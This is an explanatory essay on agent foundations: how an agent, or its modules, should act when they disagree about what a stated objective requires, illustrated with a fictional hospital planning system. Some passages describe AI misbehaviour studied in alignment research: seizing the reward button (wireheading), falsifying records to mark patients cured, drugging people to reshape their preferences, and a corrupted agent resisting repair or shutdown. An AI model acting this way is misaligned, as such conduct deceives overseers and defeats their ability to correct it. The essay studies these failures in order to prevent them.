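# How an agent should act when its parts disagree about what its objective requires

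## One stated objective and several internal versions of it

An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Many agents work towards an objective that somebody else has stated in words or as a formula. The statement alone does not determine which action to take, so the agent has to work out which outcomes it calls for. The agent then acts on this interpretation, which may be wrong. If the agent has several components, each may form its own version of the objective, and these versions can lead to different actions. How such an agent should choose is a question in agent foundations, the study of what it takes for a system to have goals and pursue them. Research on this question draws on decision theory, the economics of organisations and moral philosophy.

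### Utility, expected utility and credence

Decision theory describes what an agent is after with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better. In the example from GreaterWrong's *Utility function*, eating chocolate ice cream has a utility of 8, vanilla 5 and no ice cream 0. While outcomes are certain the exact numbers hardly matter, since the order alone is enough to pick chocolate. They start to matter when the agent has to choose between gambles. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

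EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o of the action a.

Suppose chocolate has a utility of 8, vanilla 5 and nothing 0. A 50 per cent chance of chocolate, with nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 = 4, and a 70 per cent chance has 5.6. Vanilla for certain therefore falls between the two gambles. A ranking of the flavours alone would not show this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sums up expected utility theory in the slogan that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility, and treats it as an account of how people ought to decide, whatever they do in practice.

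Doubling all three utilities, or adding 10 to each, would not change any of these choices. More generally, if U describes an agent's preferences between gambles, so does kU + c for any positive k and any c. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) call this an interval scale in *Moral Uncertainty*. The numbers show how one gap between outcomes compares with another, but their absolute size has no meaning. This causes trouble when an agent has two utility functions, because the numbers don't determine how a gain on one compares with a gain on the other. To compare them, the agent needs a common scale from some other source.

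A credence is the probability that an agent gives to a claim. A doctor who thinks a drug is as likely to fail as to work has a credence of 0.5 that it will work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson to show how credences combine with utilities. Jill, a physician, must choose among three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. A mild drug will relieve the complaint without quite curing it. Of two strong drugs, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, and Jill cannot tell which is which. If a complete cure has a utility of 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, then each strong drug has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while the mild drug has an expected utility of 90.

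So Jill should prescribe the mild drug, although she knows it is not the best of the three. If she followed the rule of choosing whatever is most likely to be best, she would prescribe one of the strong drugs and risk the patient's life for ten points of utility. The case also shows two senses of "should". In one sense, Jill should prescribe the strong drug that cures, since she would do so if she were fully informed. But she cannot follow that advice, because she doesn't know which drug that is. An agent in doubt needs guidance it can use with the beliefs and evidence it has, and "should" has that sense from here on.

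### Objectives, readings and parts

The stated objective is the single goal that somebody gives the system, exactly as they word it or write it as a formula. A hospital's managers might tell its planning system to "maximise the number of patients cured". The represented objective is the internal version of that goal that actually guides the system's choices. If the system ranks treatment plans by how many patients leave the hospital without symptoms, then that count is its represented objective, even if the managers meant something else by "cured".

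A represented objective can match the stated one in every case anyone has checked and still be a different objective. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) retells an old machine learning parable that illustrates this. Developers wanted a program to pick out photographs of woods with a tank hidden among the trees. They had photographed the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy one. The program did very well, even on photographs held back to test it, but did badly on new ones because it had learned to sort the pictures by brightness. The test could not have exposed the mistake, because brightness predicted whether there was a tank in every photograph the developers had. The story is not a documented experiment, but its logic is sound.

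*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a version in which the part that goes wrong is itself pursuing a goal. Suppose a search process looks for programs that are good at making pizza. It may find a program whose own objective is to knead dough and chop ingredients, and select it because doing so produces pizza while the search is running. Under new conditions, the program may keep kneading and chopping without producing pizza.

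There is an earlier gap as well, between what people want and what they state. Soares imagines giving a very capable system the task of finding a process that rids the human body of cancerous cells without harming the patient. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. The system could represent the goal exactly as stated and the result would still be dreadful, because the statement leaves out other things people want. It is also not enough for the system to understand what people meant. Soares points out that humans understand the evolutionary purpose of sex but do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. An objective can therefore go wrong when people state it and again when the system forms its own representation of it. Disagreement between the parts of a system shows up at the second step, though how far people's original wish also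 counts depends on what one means by correctness.

A reading is a candidate account of what the stated objective requires, precise enough to score outcomes. "Cured means free of symptoms on the day of discharge" is a reading. "Cured means properly better" is too vague to be one, because two people could accept it and still count different patients as cured. The scores a reading gives to outcomes form a utility function, and an agent can have a credence that this function is the correct one. A system may act on a single reading or keep several, with a credence in each.

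Doubt about which reading of an objective is correct differs from doubt about facts. MacAskill and his co-authors give the example of Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know every relevant fact about the meal and the nets and still not know whether she is obliged to give the money away. A hospital system might similarly forecast perfectly how each patient will feel next week and next year, but not know which of those facts make a patient "cured".

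A part is a component of the system that makes its own estimate of what the objective requires. A module that plans discharges and a module that schedules follow-up visits are both parts if each uses its own estimate of what curing patients requires. The database that supplies their records is not a part, even if the system depends on it, because it makes no such estimate.

### Error and disagreement

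In these terms, the subject reduces to how an agent should act if its represented objective may be wrong, and how a system should act when its parts draw different requirements from one stated objective.

If two parts of an agent interpret the same objective in ways that cannot both be correct, at least one of them is wrong. An agent that notices the conflict therefore learns that it contains a mistake, which an agent with a single part might never discover. The agent's credences in the two interpretations can add up to at most 1, so it cannot consistently be more than half sure of both. If it had been 95 per cent confident in each part's interpretation taken separately, it now has to lower its confidence in at least one of them, and perhaps in both.

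This evidence is useful but limited. It does not show which part is wrong, and both may be. Conflicting recommendations do not always count as evidence, because two parts may read the objective the same way and still favour different plans. If only one of them has seen this morning's infection figures, for example, they may disagree about the hospital, not the objective. The inference also assumes that the stated objective has at most one correct reading. If "cured" is loose enough to allow two, the parts may differ without either being wrong, and the system has found an ambiguity in its instructions.

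Agreement between the modules does not show that they are right. If both learned what "cured" means from the same discharge records, both may settle on the same wrong reading. This is a shared error, a mistake that several parts make because of a common cause. Agreement is good evidence if the parts could have gone wrong separately, but very weak evidence if whatever misled one would also have misled the other. A system that looked for errors only where its parts disagreed would miss all the shared errors of this kind.

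### The hospital example

Suppose the hospital system has two competing readings of its instruction to "maximise the number of patients cured". Reading A counts patients who are free of symptoms at discharge, and Reading B counts those who are free of symptoms a year later. The system must choose one of three treatment plans. The table gives each plan's score per 100 patients and the system's credence that each reading is correct. The figures are fictional.

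| | Reading A: free of symptoms at discharge | Reading B: free of symptoms a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 90 | 20 |
| Plan Y | 40 | 60 |
| Plan Z | 48 | 50 |
| Credence in the reading | 0.45 | 0.55 |

One can think of plan X as a treatment that quickly suppresses symptoms, most of which later return. Plan Y works slowly, and some patients go home before it has taken full effect. Plan Z does about equally well on both dates. Suppose the scores are certain, so that doubt about the objective stays separate from doubt about medicine. Everyone in the hospital, and every part of its planning system, agrees on how many patients will be free of symptoms and when. The only dispute is over which of the two columns the instruction refers to.

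A part that holds reading A will rank the plans X, Z, Y from best to worst, and a part that holds reading B will rank them in the reverse order. The two parts therefore cannot agree that any plan is better than another, and every choice gives something up under at least one reading. If the agent acts on the likelier reading, B, it will adopt Y. But its credence in reading A is 0.45, so there is a substantial chance that Y is the worst of the three plans.

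Plan Z resembles Jill's mild drug in that it is neither the best option nor a disaster under either reading. That resemblance isn't enough to decide whether to choose it, because Plan Z gives up much more for safety. The mild drug fell only 10 points short of a complete cure, while Plan Z falls 10 short of the best plan under reading B and 42 short under reading A. Both columns count patients, but the table doesn't show that one more patient under A is worth exactly one more under B. That is an assumption, though it may well be a reasonable one.

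### Where the question comes from

The oldest source is the philosophy of moral uncertainty, which asks how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is true. Catholic theologians argued over this from the sixteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jansenists in the seventeenth century held that one must avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits were more permissive. Sustained modern discussion began with Ted Lockhart's 2000 book, but twenty years later MacAskill and colleagues counted only one book and fewer than twenty articles that treated the topic at length. The economics of teams began separately with *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955), which studied the team as a particularly simple form of organisation. Radner (2018), who developed the theory with Marschak, defines the members of a team as having common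 interests and beliefs but controlling different decisions and possibly acting on different information. Under this definition, members can fail to coordinate but cannot disagree about what their common interest is. *Theory of Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert, 2003) loosened this restriction for computing processes. Each process can be seen as pursuing a private utility function, and the designer must choose those functions so that the whole does well by a single "world" utility. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) introduced doubt about the objective itself into the theory of artificial agents. It proposed "value learners", agents that maximise a utility function they do not know at the outset and treat some of their observations as evidence about it. In Dewey's toy case, an agent that fully trusts its programmers gives probability 1 to the utility function that puts cake above death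 if they have said that cake is better, and probability 0 if they have said the opposite. Demski and Garrabrant's work on embedded agency, which first appeared as a series of posts in 2018, added that an agent's parts may work at cross purposes, as when a system for building houses starts up a component concerned only with stairs. More recently, London and Mohseni (2025) have questioned a premise that much of this work takes from decision theory. They point out that the best arguments for maximising expected utility presume an agent whose values are already stable. In their models, agents that refine their values as they go do better than agents that simply maximise the ones they started with.

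## What makes an internal objective correct or mistaken

An agent judges its options by its represented objective, so it is hard to see how it could ever find that objective mistaken. If the hospital system ranks plans by how many patients are free of symptoms at discharge, it will presumably judge a proposal to use some other count in the same way. One can set the puzzle out as an argument with four premises:

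1. An agent's objective is the utility function that currently guides its choices.
2. An agent judges everything by its objective, including any proposal to change that objective.
3. A utility function never comes out as mistaken when it is also the standard of judgement.
4. An objective is mistaken only if the agent that has it could judge it to be mistaken.

The first three premises imply that an agent cannot judge its represented objective to be mistaken. With the fourth, they imply that no represented objective is ever mistaken. That can't be right, because the program that sorted photographs by brightness, when its developers wanted it to detect tanks, had plainly gone wrong.

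The premise about using a function to judge itself is the hardest to deny. Suppose the hospital system holds reading A and considers switching to reading B. If it keeps A, it will choose plan X, which scores 90 under A. If it switches, it will choose plan Y, which scores only 40 under A, so it keeps A. A system that holds B keeps B for the same reason, since plan Y scores 60 under B and plan X scores 20. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves a general version of this result for an idealised agent that can rewrite itself. The agent makes a change only if its present utility function scores the result strictly higher, and it never chooses to change that function. The result is not specific to one kind of utility function, so the fact that an agent keeps its objective is no evidence that the objective is a good one.

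The argument can still fail for other reasons. One objection is that an agent's objective is a pointer to something else, not the function currently guiding the agent. Another is that an agent can make a mistake it cannot detect, and that the standard for mistakes is what its designers intended.

### The objective as a pointer

The executor of a will has an objective of the pointer kind. She aims to do what the will requires, which may differ from what she thinks it requires. If she has misread a clause, she is failing by her own standard and would want somebody to tell her. She acts on her present understanding of the will, but that understanding is only an estimate of her objective.

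Dewey's value learners work in this way. The formula in his paper sums over streams of the agent's own observations and actions. A later article, which credits its content to Dewey, gives a version that sums over possible worlds, and *Cake, or death!* goes through that version term by term. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σ_w p(w | e, a) × Σ_u u(w) × p(C(u) | w).

The symbols mean the following:

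- a is one of the actions open to the agent.
- e is the evidence the agent has already seen.
- w is a possible world, including its past and future, and the outer sum runs over all the worlds under consideration.
- p(w | e, a) is the probability that the agent is in world w, given its evidence and the action. This term covers ordinary doubt about facts.
- u is a candidate utility function and u(w) is the utility it gives to world w. In the hospital example, each reading supplies one such function. The formula takes for granted that the candidates are already on a common scale.
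- C(u) is the claim "u is correct", and p(C(u) | w) is the probability that this claim is true if the agent is in world w.

Suppose the managers tell the hospital system to count cures as the hospital's funding contract does, but the system has not seen the contract. C(u) then means "u counts cures as the contract does". If the system adopts plan X in a world where the contract counts patients at discharge, reading A is certainly correct and the inner sum is 1 × 90 + 0 × 20 = 90. If the contract instead counts patients a year later, the inner sum is 20. If the contract is vague, even a careful reader might be only 70 per cent confident in A, and the inner sum would then be 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69. The outer sum averages these values, weighted by how likely each contract is.

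The formula separates doubt about which contract exists from doubt about what a given contract makes correct, but it does not define "correct". Dewey's account leaves open whether C(u) should mean that u is true or that humans believe it is. *Cake, or death!* adds that some moral realists would drop C altogether, because they think the facts about a world already determine what is valuable in it.

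Choosing C and the probabilities p(C(u) | w) amounts to choosing a meta-utility function, a rule that determines which utility function is correct in each possible world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues, in a reference article on moral uncertainty, give a deliberately odd example in which eating cake is worth 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald killed President Kennedy, and 10 if Kennedy killed Oswald. If pie is worth 9 in every world, an agent with this rule has a reason to study political history, because who killed whom determines which dessert it should take. The example shows that the facts that determine which objective is correct need not be related to what the objective is about.

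An agent built like this can discover that its current estimate is mistaken, which the original argument seemed to rule out. But it cannot discover in the same way that its meta-utility function is mistaken. Suppose its designers define C(u) as "the programmers have said that u is correct", when they should have written "the programmers would say so after careful thought". The agent will then treat a programmer's slip of the tongue as final, and its own rule will not count this as an error. The original puzzle now applies to the meta-utility function instead. That may still be progress, because it can be easier to state where an answer is recorded than to write out the whole answer.

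### Correctness by the designers' lights

Calling the rule itself mistaken requires a standard outside the agent, and the obvious candidate is what its designers intended. On this view, an agent can follow its rule perfectly and still be wrong because the rule isn't what they intended.

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) defines misalignment as E[|u̇ − ũ|], the expected absolute difference between the designer's true utility function, u̇, and the agent's, ũ. The expectation covers the histories that the agent's own behaviour produces. The designer's function scores states of the world, but the agent's scores only its actions and observations, so the paper first converts u̇ into its expected value given those actions and observations. It also rescales both functions to have an average of 0 and an average square of 1, so that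 merely doubling one function's values doesn't count as a disagreement.

With two equally likely histories, for example, each rescaled function must give one history +1 and the other −1. The misalignment is 0 if both functions favour the same history and 2 if they favour different ones. Because the measure is an average, rare histories contribute little to it, so an objective that goes badly wrong only in unusual circumstances can have a low misalignment. The brightness detector would have had no misalignment in a world where tanks appeared only on cloudy days.

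This answer explains how people can call an agent's objective wrong, but it gives the agent no reason to change that objective. The two answers agree if C(u) means "u is what the designers intended", because a mistake by the designers' standard is then also a mistake by the agent's. The two standards differ only when the pointer refers to something else, such as the programmers' words or the contents of a database.

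The combination assumes that the designers' intention is definite enough to identify. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, doubts this for human values in general. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes people as having pieces of values, formed in various real and imagined environments, that often contradict each other when one tries to formalise them. If he is right, some questions about what the designers intended will have no answer until somebody decides them.

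### Stable pointers to value

A pointer to people's intentions also needs some physical route by which those intentions reach the agent, and the agent may be able to interfere with that route. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises a reward signal. They imagine its programmers pressing a button whenever they like what it does. For such an agent, seizing the button is a better strategy than working out what the programmers want. Building the button into the agent as a box that punishes attempts to alter it would not help, because an agent that understood the situation would still have a motive to take control of the box. Taking control of the reward signal in this way is usually called wireheading.

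Dewey's alternative is an agent that scores predicted outcomes with its current utility function. Suppose the hospital system can edit the "cured" field in its patient records, and one plan leaves all 100 patients ill but marks them as cured. A system that maximises the number of patients marked as cured predicts a score of 100, so it prefers the fraud to plan X, which scores 90. A system that applies its utility function to the predicted state of the patients gives the fraud a score of 0, because none of them would be free of symptoms. Both systems predict the same events and differ only in how they score them.

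This protects the scoring only if the system's data has not been falsified. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with a reward function from tampering with its inputs. In the hospital, the first would be rewriting the definition of "cured", and the second would be falsifying the symptom records it is applied to. They describe design principles against each, and report that together these principles can stop both kinds of tampering from becoming instrumental goals, which an agent adopts because they help it get something else.

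An agent that scores everything with its current utility function will keep that function even if it is mistaken. Dewey proposes letting the agent keep learning which function is correct. But the agent then needs a pointer to something in the world that determines which function is correct, such as the people whose wishes count, and that creates a new target for tampering. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that correctly locates value in human preferences and then gives people a drug that makes them want only the drug. A stable pointer to value would refer to people's values indirectly without giving the agent a reason to tamper with whatever holds those values. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the failures may come from confusing use with mention, roughly the difference between applying a standard and talking about it, but they admit that this diagnosis does not obviously lead to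 a solution.

### A flipped bit

Suppose a hardware fault changes the weight on each cured patient from +1 to −1. An agent that held reading A now gives plan X a score of −90, plan Z −48 and plan Y −40. It chooses Y, and would prefer a plan that cured nobody. The agent did not choose this change, so a proof that agents never choose to alter their objectives does not rule it out.

Before the fault, the system could have had a reason to guard its memory. Everitt and Hutter model agents whose environment can alter them, and distinguish agents that account for their own future corruption from agents that plan as if their policy could never change. Only the first kind can see a benefit in shielding its hardware. After the fault, the system has a reason to resist repair, because repairing the bit would lead it to choose plan X, which it now scores at −90.

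Under the pointer answer, a system can correct a fault that damages only its estimate of what the contract requires, by reading the contract again. If the fault damages the rule connecting the contract to the objective, the system will follow the damaged rule just as it followed the old one. The objective is mistaken by the designers' standard in both cases, but in the second, someone outside the system has to notice. A second part with an undamaged copy of the objective would also help, because its disagreement with the first part would signal a fault.

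### When the world model changes

An objective can also fail because the agent learns that one of its terms refers to nothing in the world, or might refer to several things. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology here is the set of objects and states in the agent's model of the world. He imagines an agent that uses classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The hospital system would have a similar problem if it defined "cured" as having no virus in the body and then learned that the virus always persists at some low level.

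De Blanc proposes translating the new model into the old one. He looks for a function φ that maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old model. The agent can then score a new state by the average utility of its old counterparts. To find φ, he also constructs a translation in the other direction. He translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back and compares it with the new model's prediction. He makes the same comparison in reverse, and also compares what the two models predict the agent will see. The best pair of translations is the one with the smallest total discrepancy, which he measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another.

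De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and has the goal of standing at the right end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points. In the best result, the ends of the new corridor corresponded to the old ends, the second and fourth squares to the old second and third, and the middle square was split almost evenly between those two. The translated utility function gives 1 to the right end and 0 to every other square, which is what most people would expect.

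In the corridor example, the old goal fits two descriptions, "the right end" and "the fourth square from the left", which picked out the same square until the agent learned about a fifth. The method favours the right end, which seems sensible, because what the agent sees there matches what it saw at its old goal. But this match shows only which new state most resembles the old one, not whether resemblance is the right standard. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and notes that it covers only one class of models and is computationally intractable for large ones.

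Armstrong makes the related point in the AXRP interview that a concept may have one clear successor or several when a theory changes. His example is the old idea of temperature, which led both to the modern physical quantity and to an account of how warm people feel. "Cured" might likewise divide into "free of symptoms" and "no longer infectious", and the original instruction would not determine which one applied.

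Asking the designers does not always solve this problem. *The Pointers Problem* takes human values to be a function of latent variables in people's own models of the world, which are things people infer rather than observe directly. If so, the designers also formed their intention in terms of the old model. Demski and Garrabrant are somewhat more hopeful, because what people value belongs to high-level models of the world. Someone who cares about a chair can still care about it after learning quantum mechanics. But they leave open what happens to values when the high-level model itself changes. If it does, the hospital's managers can decide how to extend the word "cured", but that would be a new decision, and there may be no earlier fact that the system got wrong.

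Another approach is to learn the objective from examples, and to learn it again whenever the world model changes. *Stable Pointers to Value II* considers a system that learns to build bridges from cases that people have labelled as bridge-building or not. The hypothesis "whatever people labelled as bridge-building in these examples" will always fit the labels at least as well as "building a bridge", and more examples cannot separate the two because each comes with a label. The post suggests asking people to classify imaginary cases set in worlds where nobody is labelling anything, but the system would then have to explain its hypotheses in terms people can understand. Armstrong accepts that the unwanted hypothesis fits the data perfectly, but he thinks developers could rule it out fairly easily and that the next best candidate would be close to what they meant, though he says he has not proved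 this.

### What the statement leaves out

The hospital system could increase its number of cures by admitting thousands of people with colds, who would have recovered at home. The managers assumed that the hospital would treat people who needed treatment. They never said so because nobody had ever filled the wards with people who had colds, and more cures had always meant better care.

Here the represented objective may match the stated objective exactly. A reading that counts every recovered cold is correct if C(u) means "u fits the wording", but mistaken if it means "u is what the managers intended". On the pointer answer, the reading can be either correct or mistaken, depending on whether the pointer refers to the instruction itself or to something else that the instruction is evidence of. If the designers' intention determines what is correct, the system's objective is certainly mistaken,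 but the managers made the mistake when they stated the objective.

Past records may not reveal such omissions, because the things people take for granted either never varied or always went along with the stated goal. In Armstrong's toy example, pictures of smiling people include the word "happy" and pictures of unsmiling people include the word "sad". The facial expression and the caption predict reward equally well until the system learns to change captions. He proposes that in such cases the system should produce several candidate objectives instead of silently settling on one. Even the number of candidates is a matter of judgement. People see two features in these pictures, but he points out that in a simple task with pairs of handwritten digits, every curve of every digit could serve as a feature.

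### Reducing an uncertain objective to a fixed one

A reader commenting on the possible-worlds version of Dewey's formula objected that the agent it describes is not really uncertain about its objective. The inner sum depends only on the world w, so one can give it a name:

V(w) = Σ_u u(w) × p(C(u) | w).

The agent then chooses the action that maximises Σ_w p(w | e, a) × V(w), which is ordinary expected utility with a single utility function V. On this view, an agent with an "uncertain objective" has one complicated objective, V, and is certain of it.

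The objection is clearly right about doubt that no evidence can resolve. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine that the correct utility function depends on how a quantum coin landed when somebody tossed it inside a sealed box and then blew it up. If the hospital managers had chosen between readings A and B by such a toss, and one patient counted equally under either reading, plan X would score (90 + 20) / 2 = 55, plan Y 50 and plan Z 49. The system would choose X, and nothing it could learn about the coin would change that. It would behave exactly like a system whose only goal was to maximise the average of the two counts.

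The case is different when evidence can resolve the doubt. Suppose the system gives each of two readings of its objective a credence of 0.5, and the correct one is written in a contract it has not yet read. It initially prefers plan X. If it then reads that the contract counts patients a year later, it will switch to plan Y, while a system that only wants to maximise the average of the two readings will stay with X. V still describes the first system correctly, because V scores a world partly by what its contract contains. The reduction therefore turns doubt about the objective into doubt about which world the agent is in, and the agent still has reasons to investigate.

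The reduction also brings back the original puzzle, because an agent that maximises V has no more reason to think V is mistaken than a simpler agent has to doubt its simpler objective. This affects whether it would accept being shut down. V may also leave out some doubts. The same reader suggested that, if C(u) is a fixed logical matter, doubt about it should be measured as logical uncertainty, the kind a mathematician has about an unproved theorem. An agent that could revise its view of C(u) by thinking longer, without learning anything new about the world, would not have a fixed V while it was still thinking.

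This algebra does not determine what p(C(u) | w) should be. It could follow the wording of the instruction, what the managers intended, or what they would say after reflection, and each choice yields a different V. A poor choice can give the agent a reason to steer its own learning towards an objective that is easy to satisfy. The agent cannot use its objective to make this choice, because the objective already depends on it, so the designers have to choose. If they build different choices into two parts of one system, those parts can disagree about what a patient's cure requires even after sharing all their evidence.

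## Why parts that share an objective disagree

Suppose the part of the hospital system that plans discharges recommends plan X, and the part that schedules follow-up visits recommends plan Y. Both are instructed to "maximise the number of patients cured". They may have different rules for deciding what the instruction means, but they could also disagree for reasons unrelated to the word "cured". The table gives four possible sources of disagreement and a test for each.

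| Source | How it might arise in the hospital | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Different information | Only the discharge module has seen this morning's infection figures | Give both modules all the evidence and time to work through it. The disagreement should end. |
| Different readings | The discharge module counts cures on the day of discharge, the follow-up module a year later | Ask both modules how many patients will have symptoms on each date. Their forecasts match but their rankings still differ. |
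| A damaged copy | A memory fault has changed the weight on each cured patient from +1 to −1 in one module | Restore that module's objective from the original. The disagreement should end. |
| A local goal | The discharge module ranks plans by how many beds they free | Offer a plan that frees more beds but cures fewer patients under every reading. The module prefers it. |

More than one of these tests is usually needed, because different sources of disagreement can produce the same recommendation. For example, a follow-up module that holds reading B ranks the plans Y, Z, X, but it would rank them the same way if it held reading A with the sign reversed. Its forecasts would be accurate in both cases, so matching forecasts show only that the modules disagree about how to score outcomes.

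Adding a fourth plan would distinguish these cases. Suppose plan W moves patients to other hospitals as early as possible, and scores 30 under reading A and 10 under reading B. A module with reading B puts W last. The damaged module puts W first, because it scores W at −30, higher than any other plan. A module that ranks plans only by the number of free beds also puts W first, but restoring its copy of the objective would not change its ranking.

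### Different information

Parts with different evidence can often reach agreement without sharing it. The basic result is a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. It concerns two agents with a common prior, meaning they assigned the same probabilities before either saw any evidence. Each then updates on its own evidence by the rules of probability to get a new estimate, called a posterior. As *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) states the theorem, if the agents' posteriors for some claim are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal.

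Common knowledge requires each agent to know the other's estimate, to know that the other knows its own, and so on without end. If the agents' estimates q₁ and q₂ are common knowledge, there is a set M of possible situations that both agents know includes the true one, and in every situation in M the first agent would report q₁ and the second q₂. The first agent's average estimate across M is therefore q₁, and this average must equal the prior probability of the claim given M. The same is true of the second agent and q₂. Since the two agents have the same prior, q₁ = q₂.

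The theorem does not cover how two agents would reach that point. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that they can do so by taking turns announcing their estimates, provided each can distinguish only finitely many situations. It also showed that they can repeat the same conflicting estimates for any given number of rounds before suddenly agreeing.

A small example shows how repeating an estimate can convey information. Suppose a patient has one of nine equally likely strains of an infection, and strains 3 and 4 resist the drug in plan X. The discharge module has a test that narrows the strain down to 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The follow-up module's test narrows it down to 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each module knows how both tests work but sees only its own result. If the patient has strain 1, the exchange goes as follows:

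1. The discharge module knows the strain is 1, 2 or 3, so it puts the probability of resistance at 1/3.
2. The follow-up module knows the strain is 1, 2, 3 or 4. The discharge module's estimate rules out strains 7–9, which the follow-up module had already excluded, so it announces 1/2.
3. The discharge module learns from this that the strain is between 1 and 4. It already knew that, so it repeats 1/3.
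4. The follow-up module works out that a discharge module with the result 4–6 would now be certain of strain 4 and would have announced 1. The strain must therefore be 1, 2 or 3, and the follow-up module moves to 1/3.

Modules that exchange estimates can reach the answer they would have reached by comparing test results, but they do not always. Suppose that a dangerous reaction occurs in patients who carry exactly one of two genes, and that half of all patients carry each gene, independently of the other. If each module has tested a patient for a different gene, both put the chance of a reaction at 1/2 whatever their results. They agree immediately and learn nothing from exchanging estimates, although the two results together would show whether the patient will have the reaction.

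Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare, in the sense that they depend on exact coincidences in the probabilities. If 51 per cent of patients carried the second gene, the module that had tested for the first would report 49 per cent when it found that gene and 51 per cent when it did not, so its estimate would reveal its test result. But if the modules rounded their estimates to the nearest ten per cent, both figures would become 50 per cent and the other module could not tell them apart. The proof is therefore less reassuring for parts that exchange coarse summaries.

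### What a lasting disagreement reveals

If two parts keep announcing different estimates, at least one condition of the theorem must have failed. They may have started from different priors, or one may be reporting something other than its estimate. They may also be using the same words for different claims. The discharge module could predict that plan X will cure 90 per cent of patients while the follow-up module predicts 20 per cent, and both could be right because they define "cure" differently. It therefore helps to ask for forecasts in physical terms, such as "no fever, cough or pain on 1 March". The theorem can then apply, because both modules are estimating the probability of the same event.

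Sharing evidence can also settle some disputes about how to read the objective. If both modules take the hospital's funding contract to define "cured", but only one has seen it, they should agree once the other sees it too. But if one module follows the contract and the other follows what the managers meant, they assign different values to Dewey's p(C(u) | w) in the same world, so they lack a common prior about which reading is correct.

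Even a common prior does not guarantee agreement. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies unstated assumptions in Aumann's proof. For example, it must be common knowledge which prior the agents share and that each agent updates on its evidence in the standard way. A module that suspects another's update procedure is faulty can reasonably give less weight to that module's announcements. Two modules that both update correctly could therefore keep disagreeing because each doubts that the other does.

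The agents in these theorems also calculate their posteriors perfectly, which real parts may be unable to do. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) shows that two agents with a common prior can very probably come within ε of each other by exchanging only on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. Reducing the tolerated gap from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound by 100, but doubling the size of the hospital's database does not change it. The paper also gives a protocol that agents with limited computing power can simulate, so that nobody who examined their knowledge and the transcript could tell them from perfect reasoners.

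This makes limited computation less of an obstacle than it first appears, but it is still one in practice. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* notes that computing a posterior may itself be a hard problem, and that the number of times the agents must do so grows faster than exponentially in 1/ε. So when modules with the same data still disagree, they may not have finished reasoning about it. The agent should give them more time, or a simpler version of the question, before concluding that they interpret the objective differently.

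Agreement can also be less useful than it looks. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when the estimate two agents agree on is approximately correct. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) considers advisers who tell each other which action they expect to be best before someone else acts. It reports that the value of what they agree on can fall exponentially as the problem requires more communication. How to combine estimates that still differ is a separate question, known as pooling.

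### Parts that cannot tell each other everything

In many systems the parts never get the chance to share all their evidence, because communication is slow or costly. Team theory, which Marschak and Radner developed, starts from this limitation. Suppose the discharge module observes y₁, the state of the wards, and the follow-up module observes y₂, the state of the appointment book. A decision rule tells each module what to do for every observation it might make. The designer chooses the two rules α₁ and α₂ together so as to maximise

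E[U(α₁(y₁), α₂(y₂), s)],

where s is the true state of the hospital and U is the utility function both modules share. Sending y₂ to the discharge module would allow better rules, but only at a cost. If the cost exceeds the gain, the best-designed team will leave the discharge module ignorant of the appointment book. Its recommendations may then look wrong to the follow-up module although nothing has malfunctioned.

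A team can also do badly when its members have the same information and objective. Suppose each module must choose between two timetables, "left" and "right", and the table gives the payoff to the hospital as a whole.

| | Follow-up module chooses left | Follow-up module chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge module chooses left | 2 | 0 |
| Discharge module chooses right | 0 | 3 |

If both modules choose left, neither can improve the result alone, because switching would reduce the team's payoff from 2 to 0. Yet the team would get 3 if both chose right. If the discharge module thinks the follow-up module will choose right with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p for choosing right and 2(1 − p) for choosing left, so it should choose right only if p is above 0.4. A module that has seen the other choose left every day for a year will sensibly choose left again.

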